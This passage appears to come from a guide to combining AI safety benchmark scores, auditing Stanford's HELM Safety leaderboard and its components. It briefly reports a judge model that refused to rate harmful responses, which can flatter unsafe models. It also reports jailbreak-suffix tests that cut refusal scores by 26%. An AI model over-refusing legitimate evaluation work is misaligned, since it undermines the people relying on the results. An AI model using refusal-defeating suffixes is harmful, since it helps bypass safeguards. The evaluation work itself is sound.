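MATH and MuSR, a reasoning test, have a correlation of −0.64 in a subset of 188 well-known models, which gives a limit of about 0.42. The limit is approximate because the proof uses ordinary correlations and this is a rank correlation. Across all 4,576 models the correlation is about +0.5, and the limit rises to 0.87. The sign changes largely because the full set includes many more model sizes, and larger models tend to do better on both tests. The two scores are therefore more useful separately for choosing among those 188 models, while a composite works better for comparing small models with large ones.

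Some safety benchmarks conflict more clearly. Given the negative correlations described earlier, the same formula implies that no weighted average of OR-Bench-Hard and either HarmBench or SORRY-Bench could correlate above about 0.41 with both of its components.

### Means, minimums and worst cases

The evaluator also needs a rule for combining the weighted scores. The table shows the results of applying several rules to the four datasets, giving each source equal weight. A safety score is 100 minus the unsafe-response rate.

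| Rule | X | Y | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of unsafe-response rates | 12.5% | 11.5% | Y |
| Geometric mean of safety scores | 86.8 | 88.3 | Y |
| Geometric mean of unsafe-response rates | 8.1% | 10.1% | X |
| Worst dataset | 30% | 22% | Y |
| Below 25% on every dataset | Fails | Passes | Y |
| Average rank | 1.5 | 1.5 | Tie |

An arithmetic mean lets strength on one dataset offset weakness on another at a constant rate. X's 4-point advantage on A cancels half of its 8-point disadvantage on D. This suits harms that add up, such as the expected number of abusive replies, but it suits rare catastrophes less well because polite replies don't make up for help with a weapon.

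A *geometric mean* multiplies $k$ scores and takes the $k$th root, so a very low score pulls it down more than it would an arithmetic mean. The OECD compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 with one that scores 6 on everything. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the first has a geometric mean of only 2.14. In the earlier example, the model that refuses everything had an arithmetic mean only eight points below X's, but its geometric mean is 0, because it scores 0 on harmless requests. X's geometric mean is 87.

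The geometric mean does this only when higher scores are better. It rewards an uneven record when applied to unsafe-response rates, which is why X wins in the third row of the table. A model with no failures on one dataset would get a perfect score of 0% however badly it did on the others. An evaluator should convert the rates to safety scores before taking the mean.

Scoring a model by its worst dataset measures how badly it does where it is weakest. This ignores the other datasets, so a model could double its failures on A, B and C without changing its score. It also tends to give worse scores to models tested on more datasets or smaller ones, because an unusually bad result is then more likely to occur by chance.

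Worst-case scoring can also apply to individual prompts. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that groups 19 benchmarks under four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The dashboard is a research project, not an official EU product. The researchers tested 18 models on reworded versions of 1,188 benchmark items and on simulated tasks built around the same requests. Readers can switch between the average over all versions and a worst-case score, which is the average of each item's lowest result.

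Scores fell by 14.8 to 36.6 points out of 100 under the worst-case rule. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both averaged 72.4, but their worst-case scores were 35.8 and 50.3. Suppose a test has two requests with two versions each. A model that fails both versions of one request scores 50 on both measures, while a model that fails one version of each request also averages 50 but has a worst-case score of 0. Llama's failures were apparently spread over more requests than Gemma's, which matters if attackers can keep rewording.

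The order of the 18 models hardly changed, however, and none moved more than two places. Worst-case scores are therefore more useful for judging how safe a model is than for ranking models. Comparing models also requires testing each one on the same number of versions, because adding versions can lower a worst-case score but never raise it.

The dashboard has a second control, which sets how much a model's capability counts. If $s$ is the safety score and $c$ a general capability score, the combined score is

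$$\text{score}(w) = s^{\,1-w}\,(100-c)^{\,w}.$$

The combined score depends only on behaviour at $w=0$ and only on lack of capability at $w=1$. Suppose one model has a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 60, and another has a safety score of 60 and a capability score of 20. The first leads by 90 to 60 at $w=0$, but the second leads by 69 to 60 at $w=0.5$ because it is less able to do harm. Both weights are reasonable, so readers need to know which one a published score uses.

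With a minimum threshold, a model that fails on one dataset cannot make up for it with strong results on others. If the limit is 25% on every dataset, Y passes and X fails. Thresholds suit yes-or-no decisions, but they do not rank the models that pass, and a small difference near the limit can decide whether a model passes. Y's rate of 22% on D has a 95% interval of about 16% to 28%, so its pass is uncertain. A stricter rule would require the top of the interval to fall below the limit.

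A penalty is a compromise between a mean and a threshold. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) ranks 135 countries on AI governance and then reduces the score of any government that uses AI systems of unacceptable risk. One such system lowers the score by 4%, and four or more lower it by 10%. The penalty is meant to stop good policy elsewhere from fully offsetting misuse, but because it is capped at 10%, good policy can still offset much of the misuse.

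### Average ranks and profiles

Some evaluators rank the models on each dataset and average the ranks. This method needs no common unit, and one extreme score cannot dominate the average. But it discards the size of each difference, so X's 8-point deficit on D counts the same as its 2-point deficit on C.

The result can also depend on models that nobody is considering. X and Y tie when they are the only models. Suppose the evaluator adds a third model, either Z or W, with the following unsafe-response rates.

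| Third model | A | B | C | D | Average rank, X | Average rank, Y | Average rank, third model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 4% | 7% | 15% | 35% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| W | 10% | 10% | 11% | 25% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Adding Z puts X ahead, and adding W puts Y ahead. The added model comes last both times, and its results give no information about X or Y. Z and W affect the order only because their rates fall between those of X and Y on different datasets. The winner on a leaderboard that uses average ranks can therefore change when someone submits a weaker model.

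The alternative is a *profile*, which lists the results without combining them. It shows whether one model *dominates* another, meaning it is at least as good on every dataset and better on at least one. No set of positive weights can reverse that order in an average, so it makes sense to check for dominance before arguing about weights. Neither X nor Y dominates the other.

Reflection AI partly uses a profile, reporting Beam's refusals of harmful requests separately from its answers to harmless ones (81.5%) and giving agentic tests their own table. In simulated conversations where a malicious user pressed a tool-using model to cause harm, Beam complied in 14.5% of cases, a higher rate than for five of the 12 other models. One of those five, DeepSeek V4 Pro, refused or redirected only about 56% of harmful requests in ordinary conversation. The two tests use different scoring rules, so their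 rates are not directly comparable, but an average would have hidden that the order of the two models changed between tests.

### Testing the ranking

A *sensitivity analysis* shows how far a ranking depends on choices that could reasonably have gone another way. The OECD recommends varying the indicators, scales, weights and method of combination. For a merged safety score, a practical routine has four steps:

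1. Recalculate the ranking with each defensible set of weights, and with random weights drawn from a stated range.
2. Leave out one source at a time.
3. Change the rule for combining scores.
4. Report each model's best and worst rank, and name the choices that move it.

The second step gives these results for the suite.

| Dataset left out | X, per prompt | Y, per prompt | X, per source | Y, per source |
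|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 10.6% | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| A | 18.0% | 14.7% | 16.0% | 13.3% |
| B | 11.4% | 11.1% | 14.7% | 12.7% |
| C | 10.3% | 10.7% | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| D | 4.5% | 7.1% | 6.7% | 8.0% |

X has the lower rate in four of the ten comparisons. Either model can rank first or second, and D has the most influence, because X wins under both weightings when D is removed.

If every possible set of weights for the four datasets is equally likely, Y has the lower average in 66% of them. This is not the probability that Y is safer, because there is no reason to think all the sets are equally sensible. A *break-even weight* is easier to interpret. If A, B and C share the remaining weight equally, Y has the lower average whenever D gets more than a seventh of the total. Readers can then decide whether jailbreaks matter that much to them.

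The analysis also has to include sampling error. Y's one-point lead per source has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so even someone who is sure the weights should be equal cannot be sure that Y is safer. The cluster bootstrap can combine both kinds of uncertainty if the evaluator recalculates every version of the ranking for each resample.

In an audit of their country index, Adeleke and colleagues recalculated the ranking 47 ways. Combining seven ways of putting indicators on a common scale, three sets of weights and two kinds of mean gave 42 versions, and rank-based methods gave the other five. Geometric means changed the ranking most, especially with equal weights, partly because many countries had scores of zero.

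The index publishes a range of ranks beside each country's position. Norway is first throughout, while China is 42nd with a range of 40 to 72, and South Africa is 77th with a range of 48 to 79. These ranges come from only 13 versions of the index, all of which use arithmetic means. Adeleke and colleagues explain that those versions match the design of the index, which is a fair reason to treat them as the main analysis. But the published ranges then leave out the choices that moved countries most, so an evaluator who reports a range should list the versions behind it.

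### One number or several

A single score supports yes-or-no decisions, and it helps a regulator who has 50 models to monitor and cannot study every profile in equal depth. The OECD adds that a composite is easier for the public to follow and can show progress over time. Readers who see 15 separate scores will still weight them in forming an overall impression, perhaps by favoring the first few rows or the harm that worries them most. Publishing a composite's weights at least lets others criticize them.

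Critics reply that the weights are arbitrary and that the total can hide a serious failing. A composite also gives developers an incentive to work on whichever component is easiest to improve, even if others matter more. There is some evidence that readers infer more from a score than it can support. When Emmerson and colleagues surveyed 21 people who had explored their dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. The sample was small and the answers were self-reported, but the dashboard was designed to make its assumptions visible, so readers might misunderstand an ordinary leaderboard more often.

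A single score is easiest to defend when its weights come from one decision with known stakes, as with the bank that knows which requests its customers send, and hardest to defend on a public leaderboard whose readers range from schools to weapons inspectors. The OECD accepts composites without objective weights if the process is transparent. For a public safety score, that should at least mean publishing each model's rate on every source, so that readers can apply their own weights and see whether the same model still comes first.

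## Auditing a published aggregate: HELM Safety

HELM Safety is an aggregate from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which publishes each model's score on every source and releases the raw results, so outsiders can check much of the work. The scores also reach readers outside the field. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses them to track progress on safety, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes them in the evidence that experts use to grade AI companies.

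### What goes into the score

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a plain average of five benchmarks. HELM scores the multiple-choice answers in BBQ by exact match. For the other four benchmarks, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B each rate every response, and HELM averages their ratings. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. Stanford CRFM's *Reproducing Leaderboards* limits each benchmark to 1,000 prompts. The counts of prompts used come from catalogue pages such as Stanford AIMS's *BBQ*.

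| Component | What it tests | Size given by Kaiyom and colleagues | Distinct prompts used | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Reliance on social stereotypes | 58,492 | 999 | Exact match |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Blunt requests for severe harm | 100 | 100 | Two judges |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, including copyright violations | 321 | 400 | Two judges |
| Anthropic Red Team | People's attempts to provoke harmful replies | 38,961 | 995 | Two judges |
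| XSTest | Safe prompts that look unsafe, and unsafe ones | 450 | 450 | Two judges |

The latest release in June 2026 was v1.17.0, which covers 81 models. It may be the last, because Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* states that from 1 June 2026 volunteers will maintain the software but add no new evaluations to the leaderboards. Anyone can still run the software on a newer model, but if OpenAI withdraws the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, they will need to use a different judge, and the new scores will not be comparable with the old ones.

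### Target, selection and overlap

Kaiyom and colleagues name six risks that the suite should cover: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. They also state that a high score does not show that a model is safe. But they don't define a population of requests or users, so an overall score of 0.90 has no clear meaning outside the suite. The suite's makers would have to define what the average is supposed to estimate, because no one can work that out from the data files. The list of risks also omits cybercrime and chemical weapons, although 123 of the HarmBench prompts concern cybercrime or chemical and biological harm.

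HELM Safety bases its choice of five benchmarks on the survey by Röttger and colleagues and a survey of its own, and it gives a reason for each choice. It doesn't list the candidates it rejected, as a PRISMA flow diagram would, so readers can't tell whether another team would have chosen the same five.

The documentation has no provenance table either. HarmBench includes 200 requests modelled on earlier datasets, and XSTest and SimpleSafetyTests have three authors in common. These two benchmarks together carry 40% of the weight, so it is worth checking whether they also share prompts. The five components contain 2,944 distinct prompts, or about 4.3 million pairs, which software can compare quickly.

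Exact repeats within a component seem to be rare. HELM recorded 1,000 responses per model to 999 distinct BBQ questions, which suggests one repeat. Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* lists 995 items, which suggests five more if that sample also held 1,000. Near-duplicates are more likely to matter, because BBQ generates its questions from templates, and two questions may differ only in which social group they mention. Calculating a standard error clustered by template would show how much independent evidence the sampled questions contain.

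The raw results make these checks possible. Stanford CRFM's *Downloading Raw Results* explains how to download them without an account. Most HELM projects take up a few hundred gigabytes, but Stanford CRFM's (2025) index for an older release, v1.7.0, shows which files to open. `run_specs.json` contains the settings for each run, `runs.json` contains the results, and `schema.json` shows how the leaderboard groups them. The run settings should also explain why HELM uses 400 HarmBench prompts when its documentation gives 321.

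### Scoring, uncertainty and weights

Using the same two judges for four of the five components removes one common source of false differences. Kaiyom and colleagues tested the judges before choosing them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated only 72.8% of one model's HarmBench responses, mostly because it refused to handle harmful text, while GPT-4o rated all of them. A judge that skips the worst responses can make an unsafe model look safer.

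GPT-4o was also one of the first 24 models on the leaderboard, so it rated its own responses. The documentation doesn't say whether this raised its score. To find out, an evaluator could compare the two judges' ratings of OpenAI's models with their ratings of other developers' models.

Some HELM Safety components use a different method from the benchmarks they are named after. Mazeika and colleagues wrapped HarmBench requests in 16 kinds of attack and used their own classifier as the judge, whereas HELM sends the requests directly. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* notes that the original study tested each model under two system-prompt conditions, while HELM uses no system prompt. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* says the original XSTest labels came from two people and a GPT-4 judge.

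The change to HarmBench can mislead readers, because the Future of Life Institute describes that component as a test of "jailbreak resistance". Kaiyom and colleagues separately tested nine models with an added suffix designed to defeat refusals. Scores fell by an average of 26%, and the ranking changed. GPT-4 Turbo dropped from third to sixth, while the smaller Llama 3 model rose from sixth to third. The main HarmBench score is therefore a poor guide to how well models resist jailbreaks.

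Neither Kaiyom and colleagues nor the Future of Life Institute give error bars for the average. A rough one is easy to calculate. If $p_j$ is a model's score on component $j$ and $n_j$ the number of prompts, treating every response as a pass or a fail gives

$$SE \approx \frac{1}{5}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{5}\frac{p_j(1-p_j)}{n_j}}.$$

In May 2026, Qwen3.6 Max averaged 0.978 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.974. The difference of 0.004 is about the same size as its standard error, so the data can't establish which model is safer, even by the suite's own measure. Related prompts would make the true error larger, although comparing the models prompt by prompt would probably reduce it.

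The top models now normally have close scores. According to Stanford HAI, most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on Anthropic Red Team, compared with 19 on HarmBench.

Each component has a fifth of the weight, whatever its size. One failed prompt in SimpleSafetyTests therefore lowers a model's score by 0.002 points, ten times as much as a wrong answer in BBQ. HarmBench's 100 copyright prompts have 5% of the total weight, and its 56 prompts on chemical and biological harm have 2.8%. It seems unlikely that anyone chose those weights deliberately.

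A model that refuses everything would presumably score 1 on HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and Anthropic Red Team, and 0.44 on XSTest, where 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe. If it chose "I don't know" for every BBQ question, it would be right about half the time, because half the questions lack the information needed to answer. Its average across the five benchmarks would then be 0.79, well above Mistral Large's 0.67.

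### Whether HarmBench measures one thing

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, October 2026) examined whether HELM Safety measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of the five components might measure this tendency, if one counts only the unsafe prompts in XSTest. On three of the four, models passed 92% to 94% of prompts on average, which left too little variation to analyse. On the fourth, HarmBench, the pass rate was 67%.

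They used the v1.17.0 results for 81 models on 398 HarmBench prompts and counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks. They then fitted item response models, which estimate each model's ability and each prompt's difficulty, to 80% of the responses and predicted the rest. If HarmBench measures one tendency, a single ability per model should predict the remaining responses about as well as several.

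They scored the predictions by *log-loss*, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the statistical model gave to what happened. Lower is better. Taking $e^{-\text{log-loss}}$ gives a typical value of $p$.

| Abilities estimated for each AI model | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| One, standard version | 0.470 | 63% |
| One, best version | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three: plain requests, requests with context, copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
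| Seven: one per type of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

Modelling three abilities gave better predictions than modelling one in all five random splits of the data. The abilities for plain requests and for requests with context had a correlation of 0.79. Copyright correlated less with either (0.45 and 0.60). Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces song lyrics depends mostly on what it memorised in training, while whether it refuses to help with a weapon depends on how it treats harmful requests.

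Copyright is only part of the explanation. When they removed those prompts, separating plain requests from requests with context still improved the predictions in every split, but only from 0.293 to 0.278. This is fairly weak evidence of two separate tendencies, and they don't claim it is proof.

Their other test was for *differential item functioning*, which occurs when two groups of equal ability have different chances of passing the same item. For example, a school maths question about cricket may be harder for pupils who don't know the game, even if they are just as good at maths. Stewart and colleagues sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands by estimated ability and compared the two developers' pass rates within each band. To set a threshold for a suspicious gap, they simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer made no difference.

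Thirteen prompts exceeded the threshold when the models were matched on one overall ability, but only one did when they were matched separately on plain, contextual and copyright prompts. A mixed score can produce this pattern. If one developer's models are better on copyright and the other's are better on everything else, two models with the same total will differ on many individual prompts.

Models available only through their developers averaged 0.78 and models with downloadable weights averaged 0.51, but no prompt exceeded the test's threshold when the researchers compared the two groups. The test doesn't measure which group is safer overall.

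The developer comparison is the weaker part of the audit. The groups are small, and models from one company share training methods, so they aren't really independent. Matching within each type of prompt can also hide real differences between developers, because the same prompts supply both the ability estimate and the test. The results depend on HELM's judges and on the strict rule for a pass. Google funded the study and employs three of its eight authors, but the code and data are public.

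The finding that one ability is too few to explain the results is more convincing, and it agrees with the factor analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. It means that a model with a higher HarmBench score isn't necessarily more likely to refuse dangerous requests. The score can still be useful, since a total can have a purpose even if its parts are unrelated, but reporting the copyright prompts separately would remove much of the ambiguity.

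### A bias test that also tests reasoning

BBQ has a similar problem. One of its questions, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, tests for age stereotypes but also requires a model to keep track of who did what. *BenchMIRT* (Allen Institute for AI, 2026) estimates how much each benchmark depends on such skills. It analysed the responses of 100 open-weight models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without using any information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. It found two main abilities, which the researchers identified as safety and general reasoning.

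BBQ scores correlated strongly with general reasoning (0.85) and almost not at all with safety (−0.06). HarmBench scores correlated strongly with safety, except on the copyright prompts. XSTest scores correlated about equally with both, as one might expect of a test that includes safe and unsafe prompts.

A model may therefore score low on BBQ because it misread the question, not because it relied on a stereotype. BBQ is still relevant to fairness, because a model that ignores the facts it is given can treat people unfairly. But including it in a safety average rewards general ability. The abilities that BenchMIRT finds depend on the benchmarks included, six of which were reasoning tests. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, and the comparison did not include SimpleSafetyTests or Anthropic Red Team.

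### Recalculating the average

The component scores that the Future of Life Institute retrieved on 31 May 2026 make it possible to check how BBQ affects the ranking. The institute doesn't state which release the scores came from. The last column below is the average of the four components other than BBQ.

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | Anthropic Red Team | XSTest | Published average | Without BBQ |
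|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Max | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.988 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.978 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.955 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.935 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.873 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.765 |
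| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.885 |
| Mistral Large | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.805 |

Gemini's BBQ score of 0.00 is almost certainly an error. Each question has three options, so random guessing would score about 0.33. Most likely, the scoring software couldn't read Gemini's answers, perhaps because they were in an unexpected format. Gemini's published average of 0.87 matches the mean of its other four scores. Counting the zero would lower the average to 0.70 and put Gemini seventh. Mistral's BBQ score of 0.14 is also well below chance, but it is included in Mistral's average. Someone needs to read both models' raw BBQ responses before comparing either average with the others.

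Leaving out BBQ for every model changes the lower half of the table. GLM falls from sixth to last, while DeepSeek rises from seventh to fifth. Leaving out XSTest instead raises GLM's average to 0.90 and moves it to fifth. The top three models stay the same whichever component is removed, but without XSTest, GPT-5.5 moves ahead of Qwen by less than the rounding error in the scores.

The equal weights also hide how much each component affects the differences between models. If $x_j$ is the score on component $j$ and $T$ is the sum of all five, then

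$$\text{share}_j = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_j, T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}$$

is the part of the variation in the total that comes from component $j$. The five shares add up to 100%. Component scores published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) for six earlier models allow a comparison with the seven models above other than Gemini.

| Component | Nominal weight | Share, six models, November 2025 | Share, seven models, May 2026 |
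|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 20% | 82% | 33% |
| BBQ | 20% | 5% | 48% |
| Other three together | 60% | 13% | 19% |

In 2025, the average ranked models much as HarmBench alone would, because they scored almost the same on everything else. Six months later, nearly half the variation came from BBQ, the component least related to safety, and some of that variation probably came from unreadable answers. These percentages are rough because there are so few models, but the change is too large to ignore. Comparing the two sets of averages would therefore mean comparing different mixtures of the components.

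The component scores limit how much removing the copyright prompts could change the overall averages, but finding the actual effect on the ranking would require prompt-level results. DeepSeek scored 0.68 on HarmBench, which is 272 points out of 400. If it failed every copyright prompt, removing them would raise its HarmBench score to 0.91 and its overall average by 0.045. If it passed them all, removing them would lower its overall average by 0.021. Either change is larger than the gap between DeepSeek and GLM, so their order could depend on how well each avoids reproducing copyrighted text.

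### A checklist for any aggregate

| Check | Sign that something is wrong |
|---|---|
| Target | Nobody can say which requests or users the score describes |
| Selection | The makers list the datasets they chose but not those they rejected |
| Shared ancestry | Several sources draw on one earlier dataset, and nobody has matched the prompts |
| Near-duplicates | Many prompts come from one template but count as independent |
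| Methods | A component keeps a benchmark's name but changes its attacks or judge |
| Implausible scores | A capable model scores below random guessing |
| Trivial strategies | A model that refuses everything beats a real one |
| Uncertainty | Neighbouring models differ by less than the standard error |
| Weights | One component accounts for most of the variation between models |
| Missing results | The component scores do not add up to the published average |
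| Stability | Removing one component reorders the models a reader is choosing between |
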